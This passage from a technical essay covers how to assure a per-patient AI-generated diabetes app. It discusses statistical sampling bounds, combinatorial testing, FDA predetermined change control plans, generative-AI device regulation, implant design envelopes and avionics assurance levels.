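Suppose that a fraction p of the generator's variants are faulty, and the company examines n of them, chosen at random. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a serious complication with a new operation. The rule works when n is above about 30.

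If the company examines 3,000 variants and finds no faults, it can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. At ten minutes each, the reviews take 500 hours, which is practical. But with a failure rate just under 0.1%, a service that produces 10 million variants a day could send out almost 10,000 faulty ones daily, and the diabetes app could send out 520 a year. These figures are upper limits, and the true numbers may be far lower, but the sample cannot establish that.

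By the same rule, to support the stronger claim of fewer than one faulty variant among the next N, a company has to examine 3N variants and find no faults. For one year of the diabetes app, that is 1.56 million variants, three times as many as the patients will use.

If the company finds k faults, the upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of finding k or fewer falls to 5%.

| Faults found | 95% upper bound | Bound from 3,000 variants | Variants needed to support 0.1% |
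|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ n | 0.26% | 7,800 |

The company should count each kind of harm separately. Finding three misaligned headings does not weaken the evidence about wrong carbohydrate amounts, which is still no faults in a sample of 3,000.

After a failure, engineers will want to edit the instructions and start a new sample, but repeated attempts can let a faulty generator pass by chance. If the true failure rate is 0.1% and the edits do nothing, each new sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures, so the generator has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a stricter rule, which Bev Littlewood and David Wright worked out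 in 1997. Testers keep counting the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. If they begin by treating every failure rate as equally likely and want to be 99% sure that the next 46 runs will succeed, they need 4,602 runs if none fails, 9,229 if one does and 13,855 if two do.

### Covering the combinations in a catalogue

A random sample contains mostly common screens, so it can easily miss a fault that appears only when two unusual options meet. If the generator chooses from a catalogue, engineers can list the options and pick tests that bring them together. This is *combinatorial testing*. With three on-off options there are eight combinations, but four tests are enough to try every pair of options in all four ways:

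| Test | Large text | Dark colours | Spoken labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The saving grows quickly with the number of options. Twenty independent on-off options have 1,048,576 combinations, but eight tests can cover all four on-off settings of every pair. In one test, every option is off. Across the other seven, engineers turn each option on in a different set of four tests. Any two sets of four drawn from seven tests must overlap, so every pair of options is on together at least once. The two sets also differ, so each option is on at least once while the other is off. There are 35 ways to choose four tests from seven, which is enough for 20 options.

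Eight tests may miss a fault that needs three options. For example, the low-glucose warning might fall below the visible screen only when large buttons, a long heading and a small phone are combined, and the eight tests may not include that combination. Engineers can cover every set of three options by adding tests, but they also have to account for the order of components on the screen. The 18 components in A2UI's basic catalogue can appear in about 6.4 quadrillion orders, even if each appears exactly once. Two screens, one in the reverse order of the other, would place every component both above and below every other, but they would not place every pair next to each other.

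Combinatorial tests find faults but don't measure how common they are, because engineers pick the combinations for coverage and patients don't use them equally often. The company therefore also needs a random sample.

Free code has no list of options to combine. Two programs that both have "large text on" may share no lines, and one may store the meal log correctly while the other loses it, so testing the first gives no evidence about the second. Engineers can still combine features of the request, such as the language, phone size and type of work rota. This gives the generator a good spread of tasks, but each combination can produce a large number of possible programs, so the company would still have to sample many variants of each.

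### What the numbers take for granted

The 3/n bound holds only if the generator stays the same, the sample resembles real use, the reviewers recognise faulty variants, and the results are independent.

A product can have several generators, because each combination of model and reasoning effort counts as one. ChatGPT's Intelligent UI runs on two models, each at several levels of effort. If there were three levels, the maker would need six samples of 3,000 to support the 0.1% figure for every combination. A company that rents its model also has to watch for unannounced changes by the vendor. With deterministic inference, it could run a few fixed requests every day and compare digests of the results, since any difference would mean something had changed.

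The sample should resemble real use because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, a program's reliability depends on its environment and can vary considerably from one user to another. If 1% of patients use a screen reader, a random sample of 3,000 includes about 30 of their variants. Even if all 30 work without failures, the company can claim only that the failure rate for that group is below about 10%, so it has to sample such groups separately. Real requests are also vaguer than the ones testers write, and SelfEvolve's method of writing new functions did much worse with vague requests.

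If reviewers miss half of all faults at random, the bound doubles to 0.2%. But if they work from saved screenshots, they can't tell when the reading under "Now" is an hour old, so they can't estimate how often that happens, however many screenshots they check. The company can estimate what share of faults its reviewers miss by hiding variants with known faults in the sample, but only for the kinds of fault it thinks to plant.

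Variants are not independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose the 3,000 variants come from 300 patients, ten per patient, and variants from the same patient tend to fail together, for example because they all depend on the same unusual insulin schedule. If the correlation within a patient is 0.3, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 3,000 variants then provide as much evidence as about 811 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

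### When the model or the instructions change

A new model version is strictly a new generator, so the failure rate measured on the old one no longer applies, and the company has sampled no variants from the new one. Changing one sentence in the instructions has the same effect, because the model processes all the instructions together, and a new line about the weekly summary could alter how it writes reminders. The company can keep its proofs about the shared base, which the update doesn't change, and each variant still has to pass the checker.

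Examining 3,000 new variants after every edit would take 500 hours per edit, or 26,000 hours a year for weekly edits. This is a good reason to release edits in batches. The company might also hope that a smaller sample would be enough, reasoning that the new generator is probably at least as good as the old one.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what this hope is worth. They use *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which an assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can justify, and the method finds the worst result consistent with them. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. Both beliefs may be true with a probability of only 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. In the worst case, the new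 system fails every time if either is false, so without any new tests the expected failure rate is

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.11

or 11%. That is a terrible figure for a replacement that the assessor thinks is probably fine. However, a few tests improve it greatly, since a system that always fails can't pass even one. After ten clean tests, the worst case is about 0.5%, and after 1,000 it is 0.104%. It never falls below 0.1%, however long the testing continues, because the assessor's only firm belief about the old system stops there.

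For the diabetes company, a clean sample of 1,000 after an update would therefore restore most of the old claim. Somebody with no prior opinion would need about 4,600 clean variants to become 99% sure of a rate below 0.1%. The company may struggle to justify the 90% figure, since a new model can be better on average and still fail on one instruction that its predecessor followed. But the figure matters less than one might expect, because the same formula gives about 0.13% after 1,000 clean tests even if the assessor is only 50% sure that the new generator is no worse. The belief matters most when there are no tests, and a company in a hurry would want to rely on it in that case.

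Littlewood and colleagues also warn against the seemingly cautious shortcut of using everything known about the old system's failure rate as the starting belief about the new one. This gives optimistic results even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse.

### Very low failure rates

For some failures, one in 1,000 is far too many. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion per flight hour. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, calculates how much testing it would take to confirm such figures. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

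Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion from the other direction. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so after a thousand hours without failure, there is only an even chance of another thousand. Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove this limit, because the common faults appear first and the later ones take longer and longer to find. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

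Part of this argument does not apply to a generator. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They considered this exception irrelevant to flight controls, but it applies to the diabetes app, which needs only one variant per patient per week. The company can generate test variants on as many machines as it can afford. To support a failure rate of one in a million, it needs 3 million variants without a failure. If each takes a minute to generate, 1,000 machines could produce them in about two days.

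Reviewing them would then take 500,000 hours. Automated reviewers would be faster, but the claim would only be as good as their ability to recognise a fault. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and made the same point about testing in general. Cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, so the limit was increasingly whether people could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results. Other writers had attributed to them a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, but they denied ever having set one.

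Testing a large sample of variants can't make up for shallow tests of each one. An old argument for trusting a product is that its maker's methods have always worked. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer started with no opinion, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini considered this weak support because a company completes few large projects. Ten successes give 11 ÷ 12, or 92%. A generator can complete 3,000 projects in an afternoon, and 3,000 successes give 99.97%. But a success in their argument was a product that met its ultra-high reliability target, and nobody can establish that about a screen in ten minutes. For example, a reviewer who opens a reminder screen once won't learn what it does when the clocks change.

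The company could multiply the generator's and checker's error rates to get a low estimate of how many dangerous variants reach patients. If the generator makes one dangerous variant in 1,000 and the checker misses one dangerous variant in 1,000, then one variant in a million should be dangerous and reach a patient. This holds only if the checker misses the generator's faults no more often than it misses other faults. As with separately written programs, shared weaknesses could make the true rate much higher, and Butler and Finelli show how easily testing can miss this. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, joint failures could be 1,000 times more common than independence predicts, and a hundred years of testing would probably still not reveal one.

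The company can avoid the assumption by measuring the checker on faults that the generator has actually made. By the 3/n rule, the checker would have to catch 300 out of 300 faults to support a miss rate below 1%. At one fault per 1,000 variants, collecting 300 faults would take 300,000 variants, and human reviewers would have to find the faults without the checker's help.

### Starting from other evidence

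These pessimistic results mostly assume that the observer starts with no opinion. Engineers usually know something before testing begins, and Bayesian methods let them combine that knowledge with the test results. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all. But an optimistic starting belief can affect the estimate more than the test results do, so the researchers at City St George's, University of London, who developed the conservative version of these methods look for the worst case.

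Salako and Muhammad's conservative method requires many more test runs. In the example with 46 future runs, they replace the belief that every failure rate is equally likely with three much looser statements that are consistent with it. The number of clean runs needed rises from 4,602 to 46,861. With one failure, the total rises from 9,229 to 52,320. If the starting statements are vague enough, no number of successes after a single failure can support the claim. They concede that showing ultra-high reliability is often infeasible, and that the conservative method can help only when the starting beliefs strongly influence the answer.

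If tests may be correlated, a long run of clean results can eventually reduce confidence in a system. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who begins 75% confident that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses, but suspects that the tests may be correlated. As clean results accumulate, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 first rises and then falls. This is because a very long run without failures could mean that the system is excellent, or that it would pass regardless, for example because the tests are too easy or the judging program misses failures. More clean results can't show which explanation is right, but a few failures sometimes can, since they show that the tests are able to detect something. Planting faulty variants in the company's sample should help in a similar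 way.

The fall in confidence disappears if the assessor has reason to think that the system might contain no faults at all. Salako and Zhao use the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system that is simple enough for an assessor to be 70% confident that it is perfect. Clean tests then keep raising confidence, towards a ceiling of roughly

θ ÷ (θ + φ)

where θ is the initial confidence in perfection and φ is the initial suspicion that failures cluster together. With θ at 0.7 and φ at 0.1, the ceiling is 87.5%, and getting past it takes some other kind of evidence.

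Nobody could reasonably be 70% confident that a large language model will never write a faulty screen. It is much more reasonable to have that confidence in a checker of a few hundred lines that enforces one exact rule, particularly if engineers have proved that it does. The company should therefore rely on the checker and the shared base to prevent wrong carbohydrate amounts, because a sample of 3,000 cannot rule out 520 of them a year. The sample is good enough for faults such as a clumsy heading or a summary in an unhelpful order, where 520 a year may be acceptable.

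## Medical-device rules that approve changes in advance

The diabetes company can check variants and sample its generator without permission, but it needs FDA authorisation to sell a medical device in the US, and normally needs it again for significant changes. For some devices, FDA now authorises a set of future changes along with the device, which is the closest medical-device law comes to approving programs before they are written.

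### Why a significant change needs a new submission

A device can reach the US market by three main routes. Makers of the highest-risk devices apply for *premarket approval* (PMA) and must show that the device is safe and effective. Most other makers use a *510(k)* to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the *predicate*. The *De Novo* route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

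Whichever route the maker takes, FDA examines one design and the evidence for it. If the maker changes the design, that evidence may no longer apply. A maker with a 510(k) therefore needs a new one for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. The threshold is lower for devices with a PMA, which generally need a supplement for any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker assesses and documents smaller changes itself, under its quality system.

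The rule covers changes that "could" affect safety, so it also applies to improvements. The diabetes company still needs a submission if it rewrites its dose calculator to be more accurate. FDA aims to decide a 510(k) within 90 days, and in that time a patient whose screens change every week would go through 12 more variants.

### From a discussion paper to a statute

Makers of devices that use machine learning had a milder form of this problem. They could improve a model by retraining it on new data, but each retraining might need its own submission to FDA. In April 2019, FDA published a discussion paper proposing a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP). The maker describes future changes and how it will test them, FDA reviews the plan with the device, and the maker can then make those changes without returning to FDA.

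Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) dates FDA's first use of predetermined change control plans to as early as 2020. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis on 29 December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that section, a change needs no supplement or new 510(k) if it is consistent with a plan that FDA has approved or cleared. FDA may also require labelling, performance standards, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

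The statute covers devices in general, but FDA first wrote detailed advice for AI, publishing a draft in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that little had changed between the two except the scope, which grew from machine learning to all AI. The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the same three-part structure. Its recommendations are not binding, unlike the statute and regulations.

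A separate draft guidance from August 2024 covers PCCPs for every kind of device, and FDA still listed it as a draft in May 2026. The diabetes company may need to consult this draft too, because the AI guidance mostly concerns models that change through retraining, whereas a variant is ordinary code written by an unchanged model.

Other countries are also moving towards approving changes in advance, although EU law has its own test for when a change is substantial. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, finalised a document on how its members might adopt PCCPs for software. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* describes it as a list of principles for regulators and key elements for manufacturers' plans.

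### What a plan contains

In the December 2024 text, FDA recommends three parts:

1. The **description of modifications** lists each planned change, the reason for it, and the characteristics and performance the device will have afterwards.
2. The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the acceptance criteria it must meet.
3. The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the protocol controls the risks, and considers how the changes affect one another.

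The protocol has four components, and a table in the plan links each change to the methods that apply to it. FDA designed the components for retraining, but the diabetes company could adapt them.

| Component | For a retrained model | For the diabetes app's generator |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collect new patient data and keep the test set separate | Collect realistic requests and keep some hidden from the engineers who edit the instructions |
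| Retraining | State what triggers retraining and which parts of the model change | State which edits to the model version, instructions and tools the company may make |
| Performance evaluation | Test against preset criteria | Run the checker on each variant and sample the generator |
| Update procedures | Release the new model, inform users and monitor it | Deliver the variant, record it, tell the patient and monitor complaints |

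If a change fails its acceptance criteria and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and drop the change. The maker may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This stops makers from repeating a test until it happens to pass. A generator that redrafts a screen until the checker accepts it is designed to do something similar, so the company would have to justify the retries in its protocol and limit their number.

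### Automatic and local changes

FDA asks makers to state how each change will reach the devices in use. A change is *manual* if a person is involved at some step and *automatic* if software makes it alone. It is *global* if it is the same on every device and *local* if it differs between devices because of, for example, "the unique characteristics of a specific clinical site or individual patients". Per-user regeneration is automatic and local.

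The guidance allows local changes, mainly on the condition that the plan describes "what local factors or conditions warrant a local change". As with other changes, the maker should also say how often it expects to make updates, which may range from less than once a year to continuous adaptation. The protocol should list the parts of the labelling that each local change will affect, and each user should see the labelling for the version they have.

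"The phone's text size is above the standard setting" is a better reason to put in a plan than "The patient would prefer it", because the shared base can test whether it is true and an inspector can later confirm that it was. The patient's preference is a poor reason because it covers almost any change.

FDA is more cautious about automatic changes. It says it will consider them but notes that they add complexity, and it advises makers to define the range of updates with "boundaries or guardrails". It also encourages makers to get feedback on a plan before submitting it, through the Q-Submission Program.

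In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a program recommends ventilator settings, and its plan allows the maker to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition at particular sites. The maker collects data on those patients, retrains the model, checks the new recommendations against patient outcomes and adverse events, and installs the update only where it applies. The maker does not need to file a new submission. In a second version, the maker has to use a different reference standard (the measure of the right answer) from the one in its protocol. FDA would then require a new submission, even though the plan covered the change itself.

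A group of patients at several sites can supply enough data to test a model before anyone relies on it, but a single patient can't. None of FDA's six examples adapts a device to one person. The diabetes company would have to gather its evidence in two steps. It could use data from many patients to test whether larger buttons work for people with poor eyesight, and then confirm only that this patient has poor eyesight.

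### What a plan cannot cover

FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can verify and validate. The changes must keep the device within its intended use and should generally keep the same *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for. FDA's other examples show how strictly it applies these limits:

- A patient monitor detects when someone becomes unstable. After retraining under its plan, it can also predict instability in advance. The maker needs a new submission to claim this, because the plan included no method for testing predictions.
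- A program helps doctors assess skin lesions, and its plan allows new phones with good enough cameras. A version for patients needs a new submission, because patients introduce risks that the plan does not address.
- A system for finding possible cancers works with an imaging drug. Using it with a different dosing regimen needs a new submission.

If a maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale. A maker does not have to make every planned change, but changing the plan itself will usually require a submission to FDA. The diabetes company could therefore narrow what its generator does at any time, but would usually have to ask FDA before expanding what the plan allows.

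The maker should state in the labelling that the device has a PCCP and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. As the maker changes the device, it should describe the changes, for example in a version history, but leave out any that the user's version doesn't have yet. A device that must carry a unique device identifier also needs a new one for each new version or model. If FDA treated every variant as a new version, the diabetes app could need 520,000 identifiers a year. A digest could serve as a technical name for each variant, but the identifier system probably wasn't meant for this.

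The hardest requirement for a generator to meet is specificity. A plan that allows "any reminder screen the patient asks for" describes a purpose rather than a change, so FDA would have nothing definite to review. The company's list of things that can change within bounds is a better starting point. It has six entries, including text size and reminder times, and engineers can write a test for each one.

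### Drift through small changes

A series of permitted changes can add up to a change too large to be permitted at once. Suppose a plan allows each new version of a program that detects low glucose to be up to one percentage point less sensitive than the version before. If the first version catches 95% of lows, ten updates could lower this to 85% without breaking the rule. If every version must instead stay within one point of the original, sensitivity can't fall below 94%.

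FDA recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the latest version. In its patient-monitor example, the limit on lost sensitivity is measured from the original. The diabetes company needs the same kind of anchor for each patient. If a weekly rewrite may make the low-glucose line on a chart 5% fainter than last week's, the contrast after n rewrites could fall to

cₙ = c₀ × 0.95ⁿ

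where c₀ is the original contrast. After 52 weeks, 7% of it would be left. The checker should therefore compare every screen with the default that FDA authorised, and not with the patient's previous screen.

A fixed anchor for each property does not fully solve the problem, because several properties can be near their limits at once. The impact assessment should therefore cover each change alone, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. This is manageable for a few retrained models, but six properties with ten settings each have a million combinations, so the company would have to rely on combinatorial tests.

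Congress also limited how far changes can accumulate from one product to the next. A company that seeks a 510(k) by comparing its device with one that has a PCCP must use the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. The modified version can become a predicate only after FDA has cleared it in a later submission. For that submission, FDA expects a summary of the past changes but does not intend to re-examine whether each one was adequate.

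### What authorised plans have covered so far

Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 AI devices that the FDA cleared or approved in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a PCCP. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anaesthesiology. By mid-2025, the total number of authorised AI devices had passed 1,247, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Dividing 28 by 1,247 would understate the share of all authorised devices with a PCCP, because the 28 are from 2024 alone.

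The modest changes that FDA considers suitable for advance approval include better accuracy after retraining, compatibility with new scanners or operating systems, and use in a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how the makers of *Fibresolve*, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, retrained its model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training. Before release, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original and perform no worse than its predecessor in subgroups.

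Fibresolve is a *locked* device, meaning its model stays the same between such updates. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked. A more recent device may be an exception, but FDA's willingness to consider automatic changes does not show that it has authorised any device that learns unattended. The record so far supports batches of tested updates, at a pace closer to that of version 4.2 of the diabetes app than to 10,000 rewrites a week.

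### FDA's work on generative AI

Generative AI is difficult to regulate under these rules even when nobody modifies the device, because the same question can produce different answers. FDA held advisory committee meetings on generative AI devices in November 2024 and November 2025. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and accepted comments until 19 October. FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance, proposes no change in policy and does not address whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

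The FDA's discussion paper grades a function's risk by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, ranks as high risk even when the software only provides information, while suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks as low risk. Telling patients to talk to their doctor does not lower the risk grade. Functions for patients may rank higher than those for clinicians because patients are less able to spot a wrong answer.

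FDA would have makers test the finished product as patients will use it, not just the underlying model. The tests would include repeated runs, reworded requests and attempts to make the product act outside its purpose. Makers would also provide clinical evidence where the risk justified it. This approach is close to testing a generator by sampling its outputs, and a maker could not rely on a vendor's benchmark scores alone.

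FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Makers might rerun the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before launch measures one version at one time, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted.

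Monitoring suits faults that patients can notice and tolerate for a while, but it is a weak substitute for evidence about rare, serious ones. If one in 1,000 variants of the diabetes app is dangerous, each week's 10,000 variants include ten dangerous ones that reach patients. Clinicians who review a random 100 variants each week would find a dangerous one about every ten weeks, after about 100 patients had received one.

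Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the quality rules, a design change after release prompts a new round of verification, but a generative device may drift without any distinct change to trigger retesting. Lenz thinks PCCPs could help and that the quality rules may need updating. She also notes that FDA does not discuss how makers should write design requirements for such devices, although acceptance criteria depend on them. In her firm's experience, FDA has been reluctant to accept monitoring in place of earlier evidence, even though its existing guidance allows this in some cases.

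FDA asks how device makers that rent their models should detect and respond to the vendor's updates. It suggests that vendors could voluntarily file confidential information about a model, including a commitment to announce updates. Device makers could refer to this file with the vendor's permission, but they would remain responsible for showing that their own devices work.

One cleared device, UpDoc, already separates generated from fixed parts as the diabetes app does. According to Innolitics, FDA cleared it in December 2025 as a narrow function under a clinician's supervision, with a language model for the conversation and a deterministic protocol behind it. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The two reports could both be true if UpDoc had clearance but was not yet on sale. This single clearance was for a device with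 a fixed protocol, so it is not a precedent for letting the model write the protocol.

Binding answers may take years. Covington notes that FDA took from 2019 to 2024 to turn its first paper on changing AI devices into final guidance, and set policy in the meantime through individual authorisations. In October, RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported that US and UK regulators were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI. An early applicant with a regenerating app could therefore influence the rules, but would have little to rely on beyond older precedents.

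### Implants that differ for every patient

One older precedent comes from devices that contain no AI. A surgeon who repairs a skull or jaw may use a plate shaped to fit that patient. Each plate is different, but the maker doesn't need a new authorisation for each one.

Software extracts the shape of the bone from a scan of the patient, and a designer adjusts a template to fit it. The surgeon approves the design, then the maker produces and inspects the plate. The designer may vary only certain dimensions, each between a minimum and a maximum. These ranges and limits on mechanical performance form the *design envelope*. In its 2018 definitions of personalised devices, IMDRF describes a patient-matched device as one that fits a patient's anatomy within such an envelope. In its 2017 guidance on 3D-printed devices, FDA asks makers to identify the dimensions that may vary and their ranges.

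Custom devices are exempt from FDA premarket authorisation, but the exemption is for rare cases and covers no more than five units of a device type a year. FDA does not treat patient-matched devices as custom devices, so a company that makes thousands of different plates has to validate the design envelope instead. Once FDA has authorised the envelope, a plate inside it is another example of the same device rather than a modification.

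The diabetes company would like the same treatment for its variants. It could argue that a generated screen is an output of the authorised device, like a plate or a chatbot's answer. The argument is plausible if a fixed renderer draws the screen from a catalogue. It is weaker for free code, because the code keeps running after the generator has finished and handles readings that did not exist when it was written. FDA could reasonably regard such code as a change to the device.

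The envelope works for implants because engineers can find the worst design in it. In a simple flat plate, the greatest bending stress is

σ = 6M ÷ (b × t²)

where M is the bending load, b the width and t the thickness. Suppose the width may vary from 8 to 12 mm and the thickness from 1.5 to 2.5 mm. Under the same load, the narrowest, thinnest plate has about 4.2 times the stress of the widest, thickest one. If that plate survives the test, so will every other plate in the range, including shapes that nobody has drawn yet. Real implants are more complicated, since screw holes and sharp bends concentrate stress, and engineers may have to simulate several candidates to find the weakest. But a slightly thinner plate is usually only slightly weaker.

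Code has no comparable scale, so engineers can't line up all possible reminder programs from strongest to weakest and test the weakest. Changing one character can make a program that warns the patient when a reading is below 70 warn when it is above 70 instead. It would then sound an alarm at healthy readings and stay silent at dangerous ones. Engineers also can't inspect a finished program as they would measure a plate, because no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever hide the warning.

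Parts of the app do have an envelope, however. Suppose a screen is 800 points high, the heading takes up at most 80, and the button that opens the dose calculator takes up 120 and sits below two larger buttons of height h. All three buttons fit on the screen if

80 + 2h + 120 ≤ 800

so h can be at most 300 points. One inequality covers every heading and button size in the range. The generator can choose freely within it, much as the designer does with a plate. To benefit from the implant precedent, the company should express as much personalisation as possible in numbers like these and as little as possible in new code.

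The surgeon's approval is harder to reproduce. A specialist who knows the patient checks each plate's design before the plate is made. The diabetes company can't have a specialist check every weekly rewrite, so it would have to rely more on its envelope and checker.

### Three changes to the diabetes app

Suppose FDA has authorised the diabetes app, including the dose calculator, and the company wants the generator to make three changes for one patient. FDA would make the final decision on each change, but its guidance and examples suggest what it would probably decide.

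| Change | Can the plan state it exactly? | Can the company test it in advance? | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the meal log above the weekly summary | Yes | Yes | Quality-system record, with no submission |
| Move an early alert within set limits | Yes | Yes, at every setting | PCCP |
| Write a new dose formula | No | No | New submission |

**The rearranged screen** probably needs no PCCP. These plans cover changes that would otherwise need a submission, and swapping two lists is unlikely to affect safety significantly. The company still has to assess and document each change, and with 520,000 variants a year, it has to generate those records automatically. This all depends on the shared base keeping warnings and dose entry where they are. If the new order pushed a current glucose reading off the screen, it could affect safety and would need a plan or a submission.

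Adjusting an alert for each patient needs more care. The company's permitted scope doesn't allow changes to the low-glucose warning, but suppose the app also has an earlier alert, set at 90 mg/dL, to give the patient time to eat. The company wants software to adjust this alert for each patient between 75 and 100 mg/dL, in steps of 5. Its plan would describe the change as automatic and local, and could let the software raise the alert level only if the patient has had two or more lows in the past two weeks. The plan could also allow one adjustment every two weeks and have the app tell the patient each time.

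There are only six settings, so the company can test them all on recorded glucose readings before it applies. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, an alert at 100 comes 15 minutes before the patient reaches 70, but an alert at 75 comes two and a half minutes before. If the acceptance criterion is at least five minutes' notice at that speed, 75 fails and the lowest permitted setting becomes 80. The test also has to limit false alarms, because patients start to ignore an alert that sounds too often. The lower limit stops the software from lowering the alert indefinitely for a patient who keeps dismissing it.

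The company may not need a PCCP if FDA authorised all the settings and the rule for choosing between them from the start, because the adjustment would then be a feature of the original device. A PCCP is useful when the company expects to change the range of settings or the rule later and can already say how it would test the change.

**The new dose formula** cannot be covered by a plan approved in advance. Suppose the generator detects that the patient often eats again soon after a meal and writes a formula that also subtracts insulin still active from the previous dose. For the patient whose dose was 8 units, with 3 units still active, the new formula gives 5. This may well be an improvement, since overlapping doses can cause dangerously low blood sugar. But if the generator overestimates the active insulin, the patient would get too little. The company could not have specified the formula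 or its acceptance criteria in advance, because it did not know that the generator would write it. FDA requires a new submission even for the patient monitor that learned to predict instability, although that ability was plainly useful.

The company could still use the formula by making it a fixed part of the shared base, testing it on many patients and submitting it to FDA once. After clearance, the generator could offer it to patients who meet a stated condition, in the same way it adjusts the alert.

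## Avionics rules that separate fixed from modifiable software

The FDA can approve a change in advance only if the maker can describe it. Under an older aviation provision, airlines may rewrite certain parts of an aircraft's software without describing the changes in advance or showing the result to a regulator, as long as the manufacturer has already shown that nothing they write there can make the aircraft unsafe. A company that regenerates software would like the same freedom, but very little of its software might qualify.

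### How aviation approves a fixed program

Most makers of airborne software follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011 by the US body RTCA and issued as ED-12C by its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The maker first works out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. This determines the software's *assurance level*, from A to E, which determines how many objectives the maker has to meet.

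| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
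| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

An objective is a result that the maker needs evidence for, such as that the code meets its detailed requirements. Suppose an airliner's electronic checklist has to warn the crew if they close the before-take-off page while the flaps are up. Engineers break this requirement into detailed ones, write code for each, and write tests from the requirements. They record the links in both directions so that they can find requirements that have no code and code that no requirement calls for. They have to justify or remove any such code.

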